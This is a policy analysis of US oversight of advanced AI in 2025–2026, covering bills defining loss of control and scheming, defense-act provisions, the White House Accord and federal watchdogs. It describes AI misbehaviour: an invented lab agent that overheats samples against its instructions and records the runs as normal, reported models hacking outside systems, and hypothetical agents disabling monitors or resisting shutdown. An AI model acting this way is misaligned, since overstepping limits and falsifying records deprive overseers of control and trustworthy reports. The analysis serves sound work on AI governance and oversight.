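Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in the last row on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside DOE. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and training details, which CAISI and the NSA can request but not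 require.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. By this rule, a model that used a trillion parameters for every token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. If it used only a tenth of them at a time, it would need about 170 trillion. Genesis-Science-1, the open model that Arcee AI is training with DOE, could therefore fall below the line despite its size. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

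Hawley and Blumenthal define loss of control in more detail than any of the measures in force. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
3. changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
4. operates beyond the scope that people intended;
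5. pursues goals different from the intended ones;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Unlike the FASST bill's list, this definition covers resistance to shutdown, and it describes what a system does rather than what it is able to do. Hawley and Blumenthal separately define "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities. Attempts count too, so testers would record an agent that tried and failed to switch off its monitor.

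The definition is probably too broad to use as written. It covers behavior contrary to instructions, so a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 falls in the same category as an agent that resists shutdown. None of the seven items requires that operators failed to correct the system. If DOE counted every case, Congress would learn very little from the totals. The department would have to write its own severity scale, which the bill allows but does not require.

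The tests would be classified and standardized. They would include attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies and, where feasible, assessments by independent third parties. DOE would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

A developer that did not take part could not legally release its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. That comes to at least $365 million a year. The largest companies could afford that for a while, though the bill sets no maximum. A company becomes a covered developer and has to take part once it takes steps to start a training run, whether or not it releases the model, so DOE could also ask for a model that the company uses only internally.

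But the ban on release applies only to developers that don't take part, so a developer whose model fails the tests could still release it. If a model repeatedly disabled its monitoring software in DOE's tests, the company would get a report describing the behavior and could release the model the next day. Hawley and Blumenthal might answer that the program is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules, and that nobody yet knows what rate of failure is tolerable. That is a fair reason not to write a pass mark into a statute, but a weaker reason to give DOE no power to delay a release in a program that could run for seven years.

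Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. It would cover standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware, and might include a proposal for a new agency. The secretary would update it at least once a year.

A separate clause requires the program to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence" if it seems likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and might alter itself in ways that escape human control. DOE would only draw up the options, and the bill gives it no authority to take over a company. Nationalization would put such a system in government hands but would not make it easier to control. It would reduce the danger only if officials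 were more willing than executives to stop development, and they might not be if they believed they were in a race.

The bill does not mention models that the government builds. It imposes duties on any "person" who develops an advanced system for use in commerce, and American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so a court might treat a contractor as a developer, but a model for use inside the laboratories may not be in commerce. DOE could therefore have no duty to test the agents in its own chemistry laboratories for signs of scheming, even if it tests OpenAI's models for them.

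A newer House bill makes some of these distinctions better. *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the July text of a bill by Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, lists two relevant kinds of "critical safety incident". One is loss of control of a model, and the other is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible because developers should be free to look for bad behavior without treating each discovery as an emergency. But a definition in the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which again suggests that its sponsors were thinking about companies.

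In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still waiting in committee while members talked about the next Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill expires when that Congress convenes in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

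### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is the only enacted text on AGI and human control. It grew out of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July. Congress kept the idea of the committee but changed its name.

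AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which required the defense secretary to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. (The Pentagon renamed that officer's organization the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).) The members have the rank to change how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, but they also run the organizations that want it, and no named member comes from outside the department.

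The committee's main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and examine what adversaries are doing and how to defend against it.

Two of the committee's duties bear directly on loss of control. It must set out ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, though only "to the extent practical". It must also assess how AI will affect commanders' oversight of their missions and whether people will be able to override it, by technical means or through policy. The second duty is better because it can produce a definite answer. An assessor can check whether an agent stops when an officer orders it to halfway through a task, and how long that takes. But the law requires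 only an assessment and doesn't forbid the Pentagon to deploy a system that people can't override.

The deputy secretary must report the findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and its mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, found no public evidence as of June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. No sign of a meeting appears to have become public since, but the Pentagon does not have to announce one, so the committee may be at work. In a March letter to Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing but suggested that it focus on competition with China. The law gives the committee no staff or money of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues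 warn that its busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and leave the hard disagreements for later.

Section 1533 of the same act may do more for day-to-day testing. It requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Congress left the standards to the Pentagon. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excluded systems still in research or testing. The requirement would therefore not cover an experimental agent that a dozen specialists use to plan cyber operations, even though such a system might need testing most.

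### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

The next defense act could add a little to these measures. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

The most relevant provision is the Senate committee's requirement that operators be able to intervene in or stop an autonomous weapon. The House version calls for procedures to identify which commander is responsible for ending a use of force. Neither would cover an AI agent that sorts intelligence reports or manages a network. Basumallik and colleagues note that the two versions also include provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. A reporting rule would be useful because an agent's first act of disobedience may well be harmless, and people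 should learn of it before another occurs. The same bills promote the use of AI agents "at scale and speed".

In March, the advocacy group With Honor asked the Senate to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI (*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate*, 2026). The officer would have kept that responsibility after the steering committee expires, but Basumallik and colleagues do not list the proposal among the provisions in either version.

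### The bill that Ted Cruz stopped

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to an account by Warner's office reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Five days earlier, *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) described what was evidently the same bill, which would have required safety testing before developers release new AI models.

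Warner had been moving toward mandatory testing for some time. In July he introduced another bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which combined mandatory government testing of the most advanced models with voluntary incident reporting (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). In an August letter, he and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration was treating new models unpredictably (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

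The likeliest reason Cruz objected is that he was writing his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. People who spoke to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. A senator could also object on procedural grounds alone, because unanimous consent allows no debate or amendments on a law that would affect a whole industry.

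But the alternative was not ready. On the morning of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House unveiled its voluntary accord with AI companies that same day, and that the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

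A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing earlier in the month would have gone further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by letting the federal government block unsafe models, a consequence that the other texts lack. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also included a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws. Whether the blocking power would have helped with loss of control depends on what counts as unsafe. A definition limited to cyberattacks and weapons would leave out a model that deceives its own operators.

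### Do science and defense programs need such rules?

The case against special provisions is strongest for specialized scientific models. A model of fusion plasma, for example, takes in measurements and returns a forecast. It has no tools, makes no plans and cannot decide to copy itself to another machine. Its errors are dangerous if its forecasts control equipment, but engineers have long handled unreliable components with hard limits and automatic cutoffs. Most of the early model teams in the Genesis Mission are building models of this kind, and requiring each team to test for scheming would waste their time.

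Security rules also help, perhaps more than their critics acknowledge. An agent on a classified network with no internet connection cannot break into a public website, whatever goals it has learned. Access controls limit what it can read, and logs let someone reconstruct what it did.

The argument fails for much of what the programs run. In the Genesis Mission, a company's general-purpose model directs the specialized models, so it is the one that matters for control. DOE and the NNSA have tuned frontier models for work that includes nuclear weapons, and DOE wants AI to carry out experiments and run particle accelerators. An agent doing this work already has permission to use the data and equipment, so rules meant to keep intruders out will not stop it from misusing them.

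The Pentagon's case is even clearer, because it buys general-purpose models for many kinds of work. Eight AI companies have agreed to let it run their systems on classified networks. A task force named after GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, has been streamlining the work of units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Much of this is office work, where a misbehaving model would mostly waste people's time. The danger grows as the Pentagon moves from chatbots that draft memos to agents that act on networks.

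The Pentagon has rules on the responsible use of AI, but few people to apply them. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the office overseeing such use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Meanwhile, Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a tool that summarizes reports, but his claim is much harder to defend as a general rule for agents that can change things on a military network.

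In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal pointed to recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, as Solender reported. The senators thought these incidents proved that such agents could seriously damage the country's cyber infrastructure.

Provisions on loss of control would therefore do the most good if they applied to agents according to the systems they can access. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold depends on computing power and section 1533's on the number of users, so neither would reliably cover an agent that controls a particle beam. A Genesis working meeting came closer to this approach by proposing four levels of autonomy, with stricter controls as an agent gets access to instruments and physical systems. The energy secretary could probably make those controls binding on the laboratories without a new law.

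*AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, suggests that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies add tests for scheming and control to the testing they already do before acquiring a frontier model. They would write acceptable failure rates into the test plan in advance and compare the results with them. If a model failed more often than the plan allowed, officials would know to act, and they would have a reason to reject it that nobody could dismiss as an afterthought.

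The method requires many trials when the acceptable failure rate is low. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that an agent disobeys an order to stop less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, so an agency that used Apollo's method would still need people to monitor the agent after deployment, with the authority to switch it off.

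## Who outside the programs can check them or stop them?

Congress can end any of these programs by passing a law or cutting off its funding, and a federal court can block a particular action if someone with the right to sue does so. The other outside bodies can inspect and recommend, but they cannot order a laboratory or a military unit to switch off an AI system. Firings and vacancies have weakened some of these bodies since January 2025. The White House Accord of September 2026 added outside auditors, who will check companies but not agencies.

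| Body | Legal power | Access to classified work | Reach over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Laws, money, subpoenas | Through the responsible committees; their staff need clearances | Any federal program |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits; can sue an agency for records; only recommends | Cleared staff; the president can withhold some intelligence records | Any program that spends federal money |
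| Inspectors general | Audits, investigations, subpoenas for documents; only recommend | Cleared staff; the defense secretary can stop some audits | Whatever their own department does |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Inspections; recommendations that the energy secretary must answer | Cleared staff | AI that affects safety at defense nuclear facilities |
| Auditors under the Accord | Whatever their contract with the company allows | None under the Accord | The signatories' models |

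### Congress and its committees

Congress's strongest tool is its control of funding, but that tool is hard to use on the Genesis Mission. Trump did not directly request money for the Mission in his fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Institute for Progress. Most of the Mission's funding comes from DOE's regular appropriations and from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, money that the laboratories can spend on research they choose. A committee that wanted to halt autonomous experiments therefore could not do so by cutting a single budget line. It could instead attach a condition to DOE's funding, such as a ban on spending for any agent that controls instruments but lacks a tested kill switch.

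The Mission also extends beyond DOE. The Pentagon, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the departments of health, transportation and the interior joined it in July 2026 (FedScoop, 2026). These agencies answer to different committees, so no single committee oversees the whole program.

Hearings have had mixed results. On January 14, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan with one witness, Michael Kratsios, who had signed the plan. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee meant the hearing to inform new legislation, including a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act. An official who signed a plan can explain it well, but he is a poor source on failures he has missed or would rather not discuss. Members learned more at the later hearing with Jeffrey Kessler, who told them that no other department had reviewed the export-control letter to Anthropic.

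A congressional committee can subpoena officials and documents, but the majority controls that power, and Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026. Other members mostly wrote letters, which officials can ignore. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. Such a report would help with the 33 recommendations whose status the center's auditors could not verify, though agencies would still be describing their own work.

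### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a single fifteen-year term. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general early, which makes GAO harder for a president to influence than any watchdog inside the executive branch. Politics can still affect GAO through appointments and funding. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, which gave Trump the right to nominate a successor. Earlier that year, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

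GAO has already reviewed parts of the government's work on AI. Besides the staff shortage in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI, it found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center. This affects safety. If one agency discovers that a model invents sensor readings and nobody records the problem, another agency may later buy the same model.

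None of the bodies in the table appears to have published a full review of the Genesis Mission, which was barely a year old in December 2026. A congressional committee chair can ask GAO for one at any time. Congress can also require a review by law, as it did in 2021 when it provided roughly $27 billion for clean energy demonstration projects and ordered GAO to examine how DOE oversaw them. GAO found that DOE lacked a plan for meeting its legal duties to manage the projects and assess lessons from them. The Genesis Mission rests on an executive order, so it has no law of its own requiring such a review.

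### The inspectors general

Each large department has an inspector general, who audits it from within and reports to its head and Congress. The DOE inspector general could ask for every test that a laboratory ran on an AI agent, and the Pentagon's could check whether units tested their models as NSPM-11 requires. The defense secretary can stop an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans if he judges that stopping it is necessary for national security, but Congress must be told.

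On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and DOE. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law by firing the eight who sued. She declined to reinstate them because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

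The inspector general offices kept their staff and legal powers, so audits did not stop. But an inspector general who can be fired without warning has a reason to avoid scrutinizing a program that the president has compared to the Manhattan Project. In the same month as the ruling, Pete Hegseth called the Pentagon's inspector general process "weaponized" and announced an overhaul of it.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's office of operational testing by about half in May 2025. The office is separate from the services that buy weapons, and it reports to Congress on whether major systems work in realistic conditions. It would have been a natural place to test military AI agents.

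### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where DOE makes and handles nuclear weapons materials. Its staff can inspect those sites and read DOE's records. When the board makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject it. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat to public health, it also sends the recommendation to the president, who decides what to do.

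The law governing the board does not mention AI. If an agent controlled the ventilation in a plutonium building, the board could examine it as part of the building's safety. It could not examine an agent that designs warhead parts on a supercomputer unless the work endangered a facility like the plutonium building. Most Genesis laboratories do civilian science, so the board has no authority over them.

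The board is supposed to have five members, and it needs three for a quorum. Vacancies left it without one in 2025. Its inspectors can still visit sites and write reports without a quorum, but the board cannot issue the formal recommendations that force the secretary to respond.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the text is about a page long and followed testing breaches that three of the signatories had disclosed.

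Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems are fixed.

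The first layer addresses loss of control more directly than most of the government's own texts do. It covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it also makes companies responsible for keeping their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An agent that broke out of a test and into a hospital's network would clearly violate that standard, whether or not anyone had told it to. An agent that deceived its operators without touching another system might not violate it, although alignment monitoring should ideally catch the deception.

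The Accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies on December 3. (The White House now lists SpaceX where xAI had signed.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
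| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors could start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so each company can decide what its auditor will measure. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the board committees may hold their first meetings before they have any findings to discuss. The dates are still better than none, because outsiders can at least ask on January 1 whether each company has an auditor and who it is.

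### Who chooses the auditors, and what follows a breach

The companies choose the auditors. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "hire" one, which normally means they also pay. This is also normal in financial auditing, but the law adds protections there. A committee of the board must hire a public company's auditor, the auditor may not sell that client certain other services, and a separate oversight body inspects the auditor's work. The Accord has no equivalent to the restriction on other services or the oversight body.

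Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a critical gap that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An AI company could hire the same firm to design its controls and then audit them. It could also agree on a scope that leaves out the most dangerous behavior, and customers might read a favorable result as approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

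Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit if accreditation became the norm, but her argument still holds up. If one auditor spent three months attacking a company's monitoring software and another spent a week reading a different company's policy documents, both companies would have kept their promise.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the document "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out, a regulator might argue that it had deceived its customers, but that would be an advertising case and could come long after any harm. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*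 (2026).

The Accord does not cover government-run systems. It makes companies responsible for their own technology, and no agency promised to set up the four layers for its own AI. Arcee AI and Reflection AI, which supply open models to the Genesis Mission, did not sign it. Auditors could lose access even to a signatory's model once the NNSA has tuned it and moved it to a classified network, which commercial auditors have no right to enter. The company itself may not know how the model behaves there.

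### The case for self-policing, and the reply

Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. There is a sensible argument for self-policing, since developers know their models better than any official does and can change a safeguard in days. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, while Congress had just blocked one AI safety bill and could not agree on another.

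Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company had noticed the danger, but those with the power to act on the warnings failed to do so. Another internal team would not have fixed that, but a board committee that hears directly from the team might, if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

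Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Accord but called it only "a start". OpenAI's position had earlier seemed more demanding. In June its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad input. The Accord, a one-page agreement between six companies and the president, involved little democratic process, although Lehane might answer that it leaves room for a law.

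Senator Bernie Sanders had complained that the June testing order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported. His complaint applies more strongly to the Accord, because under the June order government testers at least see a participating company's model. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said the labs have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", so the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself.

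### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that follows up on the Accord is not an outside reviewer of government AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his agencies use frontier models. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is a vice chair. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the Accord.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not publish a deadline for notification or a penalty for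 missing it, so companies have to guess when a notification would count as delayed.

Those leaders adopted the task force's charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), they also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover "model control and accountability" along with cyber and biological dangers. The report is the most promising item on the agenda because the advisers could include the government's own agents in it. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) lists preventing overregulation among the group's aims.

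### An invented case: the agent that overheats its samples

In this invented case, an AI agent at one of DOE's civilian science laboratories runs a robotic bench that tests liquids for batteries. Its instructions forbid it to heat any sample above 60°C. Over two weeks it exceeds the limit five times, apparently because hotter samples give clearer data, and it records two of those runs as normal. A technician notices when she compares the agent's log with readings from a separate thermometer. Nobody is hurt and nothing catches fire. The agent runs on a company's frontier model that the laboratory has tuned.

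Nobody had a clear duty to test the agent for this behavior beforehand. The order that created the Genesis Mission does not require such a test, and the Mission's guidance on autonomy, which would call for a fixed protocol and a kill switch here, is not binding. DOE's worker safety rules require the laboratory's contractor to assess the hazards of the bench. A good assessor would ask what happens if the software ignores its temperature limit, and might add a heater that physically cannot go above 60°C. Such a heater would protect the technician but would not reveal whether the agent disobeys or lies. M-25-21, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, would require a test only if DOE classified the bench as "high-impact" AI.

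DOE's rules on who must be told about incidents date from 2017, before AI agents. Order 232.2A requires contractors to report "occurrences" such as injuries, fires, spills and certain near misses. Managers must categorize each event, and the more serious ones go quickly to DOE headquarters. The order has no category for an AI system that exceeds its instructions.

The technician's manager could still report the five runs as a near miss, if little stood between the hot liquid and a fire. He could also use a catch-all category for events that managers consider significant for safety or of concern to other sites. Both options depend on his judgment. If he regards the episode as a software bug, he can have it fixed without telling anyone else, and the next laboratory to use the same model will not be warned.

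Agencies must also report cybersecurity incidents to the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and federal law defines an incident broadly enough to include a violation of a system's security or acceptable use policies. The reporting requirement would apply if the agent had given itself a new password, but it only used a heater it had permission to use. Whether a false entry in a laboratory log compromises "integrity" in the legal sense is arguable, and a busy security officer may well decide that it does not.

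No rule plainly requires the laboratory to tell the company that made the model, though the contract may. The company would want to know, since the version it sells to the public could have the same fault. The reporting system that Michael is building is for AI companies and, as described so far, would not take reports from DOE's laboratories. The Genesis Mission's annual report to the president need not mention the episode either.

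Stopping the agent is the easiest part. The technician can switch off the bench, and DOE's worker safety rules protect her right to stop work when she discovers a serious hazard. The laboratory director can permanently bar the agent from the equipment. DOE's contracting officer can order the contractor to stop work if the danger is imminent or the harm substantial, and the energy secretary can stop the whole project. Outside the executive branch, only Congress or a court could stop the project, and neither would act in time to save a sample. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company could also shut off access to it, subject to its contract.

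Quite possibly nobody outside DOE would learn of the case. The technician could tell the inspector general, GAO or a member of Congress. The law protects employees of federal contractors from reprisal when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Five overheated samples in a ventilated cabinet may not meet that standard, so she would risk reprisal by reporting the behavior that a watchdog would most want to hear about while it is still harmless.

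The answers change if the same agent works somewhere else:

| Where the agent works | Who must test it | Outsiders who might learn of the misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian science laboratory | No specific rule for agents | Whoever a whistleblower tells |
| Plutonium facility | The contractor, if the agent's software has a safety function | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's inspectors |
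| Intelligence or military network | The agency, under NSPM-11 | The intelligence or armed services committees, if officials tell them |
| A signatory's own laboratory | The company, under the Accord | Its auditor, and the task force once reporting begins |

DOE could close much of this gap by adding to its occurrence reporting order a category for AI agents that exceed their instructions or falsify a record. That would be better than creating a new reporting system. GAO has found that 80 of 117 federal cyber reporting rules overlap with others, according to FedScoop, and a laboratory that must report the same incident several times will look for reasons not to report it.

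### Secrecy, speed and outside review

Some of this work has to stay secret, so reviewers should be chosen carefully, but secrecy is a poor reason to have no reviewers at all. The NNSA's list of warning signs for Anthropic shows that officials can share useful findings without the secrets behind them. GAO and the inspectors general have staff with security clearances who could tell Congress whether a laboratory tested its agents, how many failed and how many of those it used anyway, without revealing weapon designs.

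The programs have also withheld unclassified material from the public, including the framework for testing companies' models. The companies had already seen a draft, so the secrecy mostly kept the framework from customers, smaller developers and Congress, though officials may have meant it to stop companies from tailoring their models to the rules.

The argument from speed is stronger. By the NNSA's account, the Aires Tide team built a flight vehicle seven times faster than usual, and a review board that met quarterly could have erased that advantage. Quick action can also serve safety. A committee might have debated the export control on Anthropic's models for weeks, but a single call to another agency's lawyers might have exposed its doubtful legal basis.

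None of the watchdogs described here can make a project wait for permission, so the objection that waiting would slow it down does not apply to them. GAO, the inspectors general and the nuclear safety board review what an agency is doing or has already done. Their reviews take staff time, and a badly designed one can waste a lot of it. But when GAO found seven empty positions in the Pentagon's oversight office, the finding did not delay any weapon, and Congress learned something that the Pentagon had little reason to publicize.
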